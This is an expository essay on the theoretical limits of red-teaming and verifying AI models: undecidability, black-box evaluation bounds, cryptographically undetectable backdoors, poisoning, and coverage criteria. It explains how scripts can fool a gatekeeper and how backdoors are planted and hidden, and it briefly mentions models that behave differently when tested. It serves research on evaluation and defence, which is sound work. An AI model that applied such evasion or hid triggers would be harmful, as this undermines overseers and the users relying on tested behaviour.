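William Howden proved in 1976 that no general procedure can produce a finite ideal test set for every program. Such a set always exists, since one failing input is enough for a faulty program and any input will do for a correct one. But a procedure that could always find it would solve the halting problem. For any program M, we can write a program P that receives a number $n$, runs M for $n$ steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. Suppose the specification requires P to output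 0 every time. P finishes on every input, so we could run every test in a finite ideal test set for P and learn whether M ever halts, because M halts if any output is 1 and never halts if all are 0.

Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin (1982) also studied a weaker goal. The tester assumes that the correct program is either the one being tested or one of a limited set of close variants, such as copies with one operator changed, called its neighbourhood. The tests then only have to distinguish the program from each variant that behaves differently. If the neighbourhood is finite, one input for each such variant is enough.

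Budd and Angluin related generating such tests to deciding whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output on every input. Someone who has the tests can decide equivalence by comparing the two programs' outputs on them. A method for deciding equivalence can in turn be used to generate the tests, by discarding the variants equivalent to the original program and searching for an input on which each of the others differs from it. Equivalence is undecidable for programs in general, by Rice's theorem, but decidable for some restricted kinds. The assumption is hard to justify for a language model, because the neighbourhood would have to contain a model with no failures, and nobody knows which small changes to the weights would produce one.

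With finitely many inputs, Howden's obstacle disappears, because the set of all inputs is itself a finite ideal test set.

### Networks that read text of any length

A neural network of fixed size has infinitely many possible inputs if it can read text of any length. Recurrent networks read a string one letter at a time and update a fixed list of numbers. Bollig proves that it is undecidable whether some string brings such a network's output up to a threshold, even though running the network on any one string is quick. This is the question a red-teamer faces when there is no limit on the length of the prompt.

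The proof uses a puzzle that the logician Emil Post invented. Each letter stands for a pair of binary words, one for an upper row and one for a lower row, and the puzzle asks whether any string of letters spells the same thing in both rows. Suppose $a$ stands for 1 above and 11 below, and $b$ for 110 above and 10 below. Then the string $ab$ spells 1110 in both rows. No algorithm solves every puzzle of this kind. A network can store each row as a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and append a binary digit $u$ with the update

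$$p \mapsto \frac{u + p}{2}$$

Starting from 0, the row 1110 gives $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac34$, $\tfrac78$ and then $\tfrac{7}{16}$. Every word begins with 1, so different rows give different final numbers. If the rows give $p_1$ and $p_2$, the quantity $r = \tfrac12(p_1 + 1 - p_2)$ equals $\tfrac12$ exactly when the puzzle is solved. Bollig then turns this into a threshold question by using $r(1-r)$, which reaches $\tfrac14$ only at $r = \tfrac12$.

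This needs exact arithmetic, because every letter adds digits to the stored numbers. A network that kept only 16 binary digits of each number would lose all but the last 16 digits of each row. The two numbers could then form only $2^{32}$ pairs, about four billion, and a computer could work out which pairs the network can reach.

Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved in 2021 that transformers are Turing-complete under idealised conditions, meaning that with enough time and memory they can carry out any computation that a program can. Such proofs usually show that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer uses its own output as memory. For each step of the machine, it outputs one token that records the symbol written, the direction of the move and the machine's new internal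 state. To produce the next token, it uses attention to add up the moves so far, which gives the head's position. It then finds the last step at which the head was in that position and looks up the symbol written there.

This works only if the transformer's working text can grow without limit. The usual constructions also need growing numerical precision. Attention computes averages, so after $t$ steps the transformer must distinguish numbers that differ by about $1/t$, which takes about $\log_2 t$ bits. Li and Wang proved in 2025 that a different construction needs only a fixed number of bits, but its context window still has to grow. Bollig writes that because the general architecture is Turing-complete, researchers still have to identify kinds of transformer for which interesting properties are decidable.

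### Models with a fixed context window

Deployed models have a fixed context window and fixed precision. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of 200,000 tokens has about $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents. Suppose the software always picks the most likely token and drops the oldest tokens when the window is full. Every run then either ends or returns to an earlier window content and repeats forever. A checker could in principle follow every run to that point, so the question is decidable, although no computer could finish the check. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that nobody can certify alignment over unlimited inputs, but concedes in a remark that Rice's theorem does not apply to models with fixed windows and finite precision, and that the result that does apply to them is NP-hardness.

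In a 2025 paper on "machines that halt", Melo and colleagues argued that developers should build halting into AI systems to rule out undecidability. This works only if the inputs are also limited. The program P in the argument for Howden's theorem halts on every input, yet no algorithm can decide for every M whether P will ever output 1. Melo and colleagues' setting does limit the inputs, which Pérez-Acle describes as having a fixed length.

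Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness is not enough to make verification possible either, citing a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement holds in all finite structures. A verifier could then check one finite machine but not all finite machines at once, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying AI might turn into any of them. The objection is fair for a system that rewrites itself without limit, but it does not affect a developer who releases a fixed model and checks each new version before release. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single finite system is decidable, though often intractable.

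### Agents with memory and tools

In an agent, software runs a language model in a loop, carrying out the commands the model writes and returning the results. If the agent can read and write files, the files can serve as a Turing machine's tape. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a language model connected to an external memory could simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, without changes to the model's weights.

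If an agent had unlimited storage and time, the question would therefore be undecidable again, even for a single model. No procedure could determine, for every task someone might give the agent, whether it would ever take a forbidden action. Real agents have finite disks, and companies usually stop runs that take too long, so strictly speaking the question is decidable.

Pérez-Acle shows how little such a limit helps in the worst case. Suppose an agent writes scripts, and a gatekeeper program must decide whether each script would open the safe within $T$ steps. The gatekeeper can run the script for $T$ steps and watch. It cannot always be right and also be much faster, because a script can contain the following plan:

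1. Run the gatekeeper on this script's own text.
2. If the gatekeeper approves, open the safe.
3. If the gatekeeper objects, do nothing.

Any verdict that arrives early enough for the script to act on it is wrong. The script's length grows only with $\log T$, so it stays short even for a limit of a trillion steps. Pérez-Acle also tested gatekeepers at eight limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. A gatekeeper that simulated scripts for half the limit was wrong every time about the script written against it, while one that simulated the full limit was right every time.

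Ordinary programs are much easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the 24-instruction programs, running each one for eight steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, while running each for 128 steps missed none. These counts exclude programs whose behaviour the experiment could not determine. Real scripts are longer and not random, so these percentages do not carry over to agents. The worst case matters most when the agent, or someone who can slip instructions to it, is trying to get past the gatekeeper.

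### Impossibility arguments that claim too much

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed theorems of this kind in *Impossibility Results in AI* and found that some were too specific, or rested on implicit assumptions that limited their use. Three recent arguments have the same limitations.

Agarwal's main claim is that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once. For ReLU networks, this follows from the NP-hardness of verification if P differs from NP. Agarwal adds a second proof that is meant to hold even if P equals NP. It argues that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and some faulty system will agree with a correct one on all of them. But this assumes that the verifier can only run the system, whereas Agarwal's definition gives it the whole system, including the weights. If P equalled NP, a verifier that read the weights could be sound, complete and fast for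 ReLU networks with linear specifications.

In Agarwal's example, a classifier takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if $x$ is greater than a threshold $\theta$. It counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only for $x$ between those values, so tests elsewhere cannot distinguish them. A verifier that can read $\theta$ compares it with 0.05. Even a tester with black-box access needs only one run, at $x = 0.05$. An output of 1 means that the classifier is aligned, and an output of 0 means that it is misaligned unless $\theta$ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's lower bound on missed cases excludes this test by moving the cutoff for alignment after the tester has chosen the inputs.

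Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least one half everywhere in a square. A sound but rough verifier, which tracks the range of values each neuron can take, certified up to 49 per cent of the square but could not certify 64 per cent. This failure is a limit of that verifier, although Agarwal reads it as confirming the trilemma. The 32 ReLUs divide the plane along at most 32 lines into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece, so a computer could check the whole square exactly and almost instantly.

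In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) goes further and calls perfect safety through machine learning logically impossible. One of Yao's proofs shows that verifying safety is coNP-complete when inputs have $m$ bits and the tolerated error rate is below $2^{-m}$. Yao thinks high-stakes systems need an error rate of at most one in a billion. One in a billion is below $2^{-m}$ only when $m$ is 29 or less, so the proof does not cover that rate for longer inputs. At 29 bits or fewer, there are at most 537 million possible inputs, and a tester could try them all.

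Yao also claims that safe systems occupy zero volume in the space of possible parameters, so training will almost never find one. But when Yao sampled 50,000 simple linear systems at random, 186 of them (0.372 per cent) met a safety threshold of 1 per cent. If such systems occupied zero volume, a random sample would contain none. The proof assumes that every safe network has unsafe ones arbitrarily close to it, but a network that is safe by a comfortable margin stays safe under small enough changes to its weights. Yao is right that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and fails elsewhere, but it does not follow that the system a company has tested is one of these.

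The third argument comes from Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. His *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) concludes that any finite set of guardrails, the filters and rules that block forbidden requests, can be defeated by some prompt. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* presented the argument as a proof of that conclusion, but the paper's theorem is about something else.

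Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. For a prompt $x$ and a number $n$, consider the statement "every program that prints $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Suppose a checker could verify this statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted a proof of the statement, and print the prompt it was about. This program consists of some fixed code and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write. For large $n$ the program is shorter than $n$ bits, which contradicts the statement the checker verified. The checker therefore cannot verify the statement for any prompt once $n$ is large enough, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

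A guardrail has to determine whether a prompt asks for something forbidden, which does not require knowing the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt. The theorem does not show that a prompt's being forbidden is ever unprovable. In Vassilev's proof, $x$ even ranges over prompts that the policy already blocks. The version for finite context windows has a further gap, because in one of its two cases the statement that the checker fails to verify is false, so failing to verify it is not a limitation.

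The conclusion also has simple counterexamples. A guardrail that blocks every prompt has one rule, and no prompt gets past it. A more useful guardrail would allow only the pharmacy's 9,213 questions about age and weight. An attacker could try all of them, but the pharmacy has already tested each one. Attackers may well be able to defeat every guardrail on an open-ended chatbot, but the evidence for that has to come from attacks. Vassilev's practical advice, as reported by Help Net Security, does not depend on the theorem. It is to keep red-teaming, update the guardrails after each discovery and prepare to limit the damage, until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". This is in effect aiming for a strong search claim instead of a universal one.

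### Building only what comes with a proof

Rice's theorem concerns a verifier that must handle any program it receives. Developers, however, can choose to build only programs they can prove correct. Beckert and colleagues verified Java's sorting routine even though the general problem is undecidable. In a scheme called proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe. The recipient only has to check the proof, and it rejects any program without a valid one.

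Pérez-Acle puts this in general terms. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable set that contains all the programs it must admit and none that it must refuse, so it does not have to classify every program. The set leaves out infinitely many safe programs. One of them searches for a certificate of its own safety under the gatekeeper's rules and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound gatekeeper can never certify this program, so the program never opens the safe and is therefore safe.

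A crude rule can also reject many ordinary safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested a rule that admits only machines with no forbidden operation, applying it to every possible machine of a simple kind. It admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. An exact method exists for machines this small, so the rule rejected safe machines because it is crude, not because of undecidability.

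Melo and colleagues similarly propose assembling AI systems from operations that developers have already proved to be aligned. This is practical for some of the programs an agent writes. An agent can submit a script with a proof, and Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries suggest that models can increasingly produce such proofs. It is much harder for the model itself, whose weights come from training rather than from verified parts. A pharmacy that insisted on a proof could not use a current language model as its chatbot, because nobody knows how to train one that comes with a proof that it will never recommend an overdose.

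## Proofs about what queries alone cannot reveal

Without a proof, the pharmacy has to rely on the replies its testers get to their prompts. Some limits on this kind of testing follow from counting alone. They hold whether or not P equals NP, because they concern how much information the replies contain, not how hard it is to analyse. Stronger limits depend on cryptography, and so on unproved assumptions.

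### One secret string

Suppose the chatbot obeys its rule on every prompt except one, a string of $k$ bits that someone picked at random. A tester who sends $m$ different strings finds it with probability

$$\frac{m}{2^k}$$

For $k = 40$ there are about 1.1 trillion strings. A million queries have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one, but a machine running a billion tests a second would try them all in 18 minutes. For $k = 128$ there are $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ strings. If the same machine had been running since the Big Bang, it would have had about a one in 800 billion chance of finding the right one.

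Choosing each query based on earlier replies does not improve the tester's chance of finding the secret string. Until the tester sends that string, every reply is exactly what a faultless chatbot would give, so the tester could have worked out the same list of queries in advance by practising on a faultless chatbot. Every list of $m$ different strings has the same chance of success.

This argument fails if wrong guesses reveal anything. Suppose the chatbot's wording changed slightly whenever the first eight bits were right, then again for the next eight, and so on. The tester could then find each group of eight bits with at most 256 queries, and the whole 128-bit string with at most 4,096.

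The number of prompts needed also depends on where the string has to appear. If it works anywhere inside a longer prompt, a tester can try almost a million 40-bit candidates in one prompt of a million zeros and ones. About 1.1 million such prompts, suitably arranged, would cover every candidate. For a 128-bit string, combining candidates this way makes no practical difference.

### Failures that customers meet more often than testers do

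Few real failures depend on a single string. More often, the test prompts contain too little of something that customers do all the time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly.

Srivastava models this with a hidden context, a yes-or-no variable inside the model that depends on the input. The model behaves exactly like a safe one when the variable is "no" and does worse when it is "yes". The variable is "yes" for a share $\varepsilon$ of the test prompts and a larger share $\delta$ of the inputs after release. $L$ is the difference in average loss between the two cases, on a scale from 0 to 1.

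Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot recommends an overdose whenever a message mixes two languages, and never otherwise. One test prompt in 1,000 mixes languages, but half the messages at one branch do. Then $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $L = 1$. The chatbot's failure rate at that branch is 50 per cent, while a safe chatbot's would be zero.

A passive tester draws $m$ prompts at random from the test distribution and estimates the failure rate after release. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two chatbots, the expected error of any such estimate is at least

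$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1 - \varepsilon)^m$$

With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, no test prompt mixes languages. The two chatbots then give the same replies, so no single estimate can be close to both true rates, zero and 50 per cent. If $m\varepsilon$ is at most $1/6$, the bound is at least $5\delta L/24$. For 150 tests of the pharmacy's chatbot, the bound is almost 11 percentage points. The constant could be twice as large, because any estimate's errors on the two true rates add up to at least 50 points, an average of at least 25.

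The product $m\varepsilon$ is the expected number of test prompts in the hidden context. Testing is unreliable when this number is near 1 or below. With 1,000 tests the product is 1, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the prompts mixes languages. With 2,996 tests the chance of at least one such prompt reaches 95 per cent, and the lower bound on the error drops to 0.6 points. The bound is therefore a reason to run more tests, or to choose test prompts that look more like customers' messages.

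An adaptive tester can write any prompt, and might simply think of mixing languages. To rule out such good guesses, Srivastava scatters the failing inputs at random, so that every input has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being one of them. The error is then at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1 - m\varepsilon)$$

This is at least $7\varepsilon L/32$ if $m\varepsilon$ is at most $1/8$. The proof works only if customers' messages are spread over many more inputs than the tester tries.

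The adaptive bound is much weaker because it contains $\varepsilon$ where the passive bound has $\delta$. A randomly scattered set also makes up about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of customers' messages, so the failure is as rare after release as it was in testing. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 125 queries, the bound is about 0.02 percentage points. Someone who ran no tests and guessed zero would be off by only 0.1 percentage points on average. This theorem gives no reason to think that a resourceful red team would miss a failure that customers encounter every day.

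Srivastava restores the large gap by giving whoever deploys the model a secret key. With the key, the deployer can make every input a failing one, while an efficient tester without it does barely better than chance at distinguishing the model from a safe one. This requires functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without the key. The tester must also be unable to compute the function that the model uses to recognise failing inputs. Anyone who could compute it could immediately write a failing input, so the theorem's limit hardly applies to a tester who can find that function in the weights.

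For white-box testers, Srivastava considers a probe, a program that reads the model's internals and guesses whether an input is in the hidden context. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of hidden-context inputs that the probe recognises, and $\alpha_0$ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. The probe's quality is $\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$, which is zero for random guessing. According to the theorem, the tester can estimate the failure rate to within $r$, with probability at least $1 - \eta$, from

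$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples of test inputs and as many from deployment. For a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time in both contexts, an error of five percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 62,000 of each.

The theorem assumes that such a probe exists and that the tester knows both of its accuracy rates, which are needed to correct for its mistakes. Measuring $\alpha_1$ requires examples of the hidden context, and a tester who had those would already have found the problem.

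The correction also contains an error. Suppose 10 per cent of messages are in the hidden context, and the chatbot fails on all of those and no others. With the same 90 per cent probe and unlimited data, Srivastava's formulas give a failure rate of 1.2 per cent instead of the true 10 per cent. A tester who has messages from deployment and a reliable grader does not need a probe anyway, because grading the replies to 738 random messages gives the same precision.

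### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

A backdoor is a failure that someone has planted in a model and can activate with a secret key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then sell applicants a service that changes a few digits of an application so that the model always approves it.

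Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a classifier $h$, a model that answers yes or no. The dishonest one returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key, and anyone with the key can change any input slightly so that $\tilde h$ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $T$, the difference

$$\bigl|\Pr[T(\tilde h) = \text{alarm}] - \Pr[T(h) = \text{alarm}]\bigr|$$

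is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the problem's size. "Efficient" means that the test runs in polynomial time.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any training procedure for classifiers can be altered to plant a backdoor that black-box testers cannot detect, provided that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Without the backdoor's key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. Seeing examples of the backdoor in use does not help testers find more. If a bank used such a classifier to screen applications and caught a doctored one, it could not use that application to produce another or to work out which others to look for.

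The white-box theorem is narrower. It covers Random Fourier Features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer but leaves that layer's weights at their random starting values. Even a tester who has all the weights and the training data cannot detect the backdoor, provided that certain lattice problems are hard. These problems involve finding short steps between points in a lattice, which is a regular grid in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random weights. That result assumes instead that it is hard to find a small group of points, all connected to one another, hidden in a large random graph.

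These theorems also limit certification. Suppose an honest training procedure always produces robust classifiers, whose answers do not change when the input changes slightly. In the backdoored version, every input has a close neighbour that gets the opposite answer, so a sound certifier must reject it. An efficient certifier cannot distinguish backdoored classifiers from honest ones, so if it is sound, it must also reject almost every honest classifier. This failure covers typical classifiers, whereas NP-hardness rules out only efficient certifiers that handle the worst cases.

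This applies to a certifier that sees only the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could instead prove that it followed the agreed procedure. Such a proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and the algorithm.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network as one of about the same size that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves unchanged. They did not establish whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can survive further training.

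The black-box theorem is more relevant to a chatbot because it holds however the classifier works inside. The white-box theorem does not cover current language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts nearly all their weights. A tester with white-box access to such a model might therefore still find a backdoor, but no theorem shows that an efficient method exists.

### The cryptographic assumptions in December 2026

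Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. The evidence for their existence is that cryptographers have searched for ways to break particular candidates for decades without success. These theorems about the limits of red-teaming therefore rely on the results of red-teaming in cryptography. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that such stress-testing makes cryptography stronger.

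AI systems took part in much of that testing in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

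The black-box theorem still holds after these discoveries because it requires only that some one-way function exists, and breaking a few schemes does not show that none do. An actual backdoor is more vulnerable because whoever plants it has to choose a particular scheme, and if someone later breaks that scheme, the backdoor may become easy to find.

The white-box theorem depends on lattices, and Anthropic published separate papers on lattice cryptography in November. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that cryptographers use both generic lattices and structured ones, which have extra algebraic regularities that make encryption faster. Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. Its running time is $n^{O(\log n)}$, only slightly more than polynomial, where $n$ measures the size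 of each structured component and the number of components is fixed.

The white-box theorem assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, so the attack does not affect it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems built from unstructured lattices. Other results in the same papers strengthen the theoretical basis for those systems, so the theorem's assumption is slightly better supported than before.

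The attack is not practical even for structured lattices. Ryan notes that it needs extremely large components, while the standards use sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards it examined would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations.

A future quantum attack on generic lattices would not necessarily undermine the theorem either. An efficient test for the backdoor would solve a statistical problem called Continuous LWE. *Continuous LWE* (2020) showed that an efficient method for this problem would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems. If quantum computers can solve lattice problems anyway, that result gives no evidence that Continuous LWE is hard for ordinary computers. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) supplied that evidence by showing that such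 a method would also yield an efficient lattice algorithm for ordinary computers. Even after a quantum attack, a tester with an ordinary computer would still face a problem that looks hard.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has also led to new attacks. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents one that ChatGPT derived under Smart's prompting. It applies to certain structured problems and might extend to unstructured ones. The attack is conditional on other recent results and would beat existing attacks only at astronomical sizes. Its running time also grows faster than any polynomial, whereas the white-box theorem rules out only polynomial-time tests.

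### Planted failures and ordinary training

An obvious objection is that someone designed all these failures. Srivastava accepts that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models have hidden contexts. Models that notice they are being tested may come close to having them, but no theorem shows that ordinary training produces a failure hidden behind a cryptographic key. A pharmacy that downloads a model from a stranger has more reason to worry about these theorems than a developer who controls every step of its model's training.

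Such a failure is also hard to plant through training data alone. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who has a secret rule for recognising triggers, the inputs that activate the backdoor, and who can influence training only through labelled examples. If training on those examples makes the model follow the rule, the training procedure is a method for learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover the rule. Training therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples.

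Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

Kaneko's result assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, perhaps from red-teaming or an earlier incident, so it does not help a red team that has found none. It also excludes attackers who directly write the backdoor into the weights or tamper with the randomness of training, as in the work of Goldwasser and colleagues.

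The same reasoning suggests that a model could not learn a cryptographic rule from its data through ordinary training. But this reasoning covers only behaviour that the training examples teach. A model can also fail on inputs unlike anything in its training data, and Kaneko's argument does not show that those inputs are easy to find.

### Checking each input as it arrives

The pharmacy may not need to find a backdoor before release if it can recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game:

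1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ that answers yes or no.
2. The rules draw a trigger $x^*$ at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ on $x^*$ but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to work out which.

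The defender sees the function's full description. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could also prepare two functions, either of which could pass for the original, and the defender could not tell which one had the backdoor.

Whether a defence exists depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, and it measures how flexible the class is. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

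$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC} \cdot \varepsilon)\right)$$

and no better, where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor.

The defender predicts the function's answer on the input in question from its answers on a random sample of other inputs. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the function's actual answer disagrees with the vote. This works when the backdoor changes the function's answers on so few inputs that most samples include none of them.

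A rare trigger is therefore harder to find by testing but easier to defend against when it arrives. Suppose the VC dimension is $2^{40}$, about a trillion, and the backdoor changes the answer on a single 128-bit string. Random queries would almost never find that string, but the defender's chance of error is about $2^{-88}$, up to the constant factor.

The main obstacle is the defender's limited computing power. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions about scrambling programs so that nobody can usefully read them, that no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size. Large enough neural networks can compute the same functions as these circuits, so no efficient defence works for all networks. Ball and colleagues proved in 2025, also under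 cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no filter using much less computation than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Simpler models can be much easier to defend. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once, if all inputs are equally likely. No comparable method is known for language models.

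Even a perfect defence of this kind would detect only departures from the original function. If the chatbot learned in ordinary training to recommend an overdose, that advice is part of the original function, and the defence would let it through.

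## Coverage criteria in software and in neural networks

A red team that finds no failures can still report how much of the model it exercised. Software testers measure this with coverage criteria. Each criterion lists things that tests should reach, such as the lines of a program or the neurons of a network, and scores a set of tests by the share it reaches. Tests that score 100 per cent can still miss faults.

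### Four criteria for a five-line program

Suppose the pharmacy uses a short program to calculate an adult's maximum daily dose of paracetamol. Its rule, invented for this example, allows 4 grams, but only 2 for someone who weighs less than 50 kilograms or has liver disease, and only 3 for someone over 70. If two limits apply, the program uses the lower one.

```
def daily_limit(weight, liver_disease, age):
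    limit = 4
    if weight < 50 or liver_disease: limit = 2
    if age > 70: limit = 3
    return limit
```

The program has a fault. For an 80-year-old who weighs 45 kilograms, it sets the limit to 2 and then raises it to 3. Whether a tester notices the fault depends on which customers they try.

| Customer | Under 50 kg? | Liver disease? | Over 70? | Program's limit | Correct limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
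| A: 45 kg, healthy, aged 30 | yes | no | no | 2 | 2 |
| B: 70 kg, healthy, aged 80 | no | no | yes | 3 | 3 |
| C: 70 kg, liver disease, aged 30 | no | yes | no | 2 | 2 |
| D: 45 kg, healthy, aged 80 | yes | no | yes | 3 | 2 |

*Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. A test with customer D alone runs every statement and exposes the fault. Tests with customers A and B together also run every statement, but they miss the fault because the program gives both customers the right limit.

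*Branch coverage*, or decision coverage, is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce. Full coverage requires each "if" to be true for at least one customer and false for at least one other. A and B together meet this requirement without exposing the fault. D exposes the fault but produces only two of the four outcomes.

*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) also covers the separate conditions inside a decision. For each condition, the tests must include two cases where changing only that condition within the decision changes the outcome. A and B do this for weight and for age, and B and C do it for liver disease, so the three tests satisfy MC/DC in full. The program still passes all three. Avionics engineers use MC/DC widely. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) reports that the aviation standard DO-178B required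 it for the most critical software in an aircraft.

*Path coverage* is the share of complete routes through the program that the tests follow. Two decisions allow four routes. Only a customer like D follows the route where both are true, so full path coverage exposes this fault.

Covering every path would not expose every fault. Suppose a programmer corrects the handling of the limits but mistypes 50 as 45. Tests with customers of 40 and 70 kilograms can cover every path without revealing that a customer of 47 kilograms gets the wrong limit.

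Coverage also cannot detect code that the programmer forgot to write, because no test can run it. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should average the whole numbers from $n$ to $m$, round the result and convert it to binary, but return −1 if $n$ is greater than $m$. A faulty version leaves out the last requirement. Two ordinary tests each run every statement in it, and it passes both. A test with $n = 7$ and $m = 5$ exposes the fault, because the function returns a binary zero. But this test runs no new statements, so a tester guided by statement coverage would discard it as redundant.

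### Path explosion

Testers can rarely achieve full path coverage, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A row of $n$ independent if-statements has $2^n$ paths. Dijkstra avoided this growth by reasoning about each statement separately. Forty if-statements have about 1.1 trillion paths, but two tests achieve full branch coverage if one makes every decision true and the other makes every decision false. Loops have the same effect with less code. A loop that runs up to 40 times and contains one decision has about 2.2 trillion paths.

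John Symons and Jack Horner called this the "path-complexity catastrophe" in 2019. Spelda and Stritecky, who use Symons and Horner's argument against safety claims based on red-teaming, add that running the tests in parallel does not solve the problem, because thirty more if-statements are enough to cancel the benefit of a billion machines.

Path explosion matters less for a rate claim, because a tester who draws inputs at random from the distribution named in the claim does not need to know which paths those inputs follow.

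### Coverage and fault detection

Even if full coverage proves little, higher coverage might still mean better tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes examined this with five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code. For each program, they drew random subsets of the developers' tests, in sizes of 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on, up to 3,000 where there were enough tests. They drew 1,000 subsets of each size, which gave them 31,000 test suites across the five programs.

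They used mutation testing to measure how well a suite detects faults. A tool makes thousands of copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition. A suite detects a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it.

Inozemtseva and Holmes compared coverage with detection using Kendall's $\tau$, a correlation based on pairs of suites. It is 1 if the suite with the higher coverage always detects more mutants, −1 if it always detects fewer, and 0 if coverage is no guide. Across all sizes, $\tau$ was between 0.79 and 0.95, but this partly reflects size, since bigger suites have higher coverage and also detect more mutants. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between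 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the suite.

Stricter criteria did not help, because statement coverage, branch coverage and a relative of MC/DC ranked the suites in nearly the same order. In the database program HSQLDB, suites with higher coverage tended to detect a smaller share of the mutants in the code they ran ($\tau = -0.35$). A test can achieve high coverage without checking whether the results are right.

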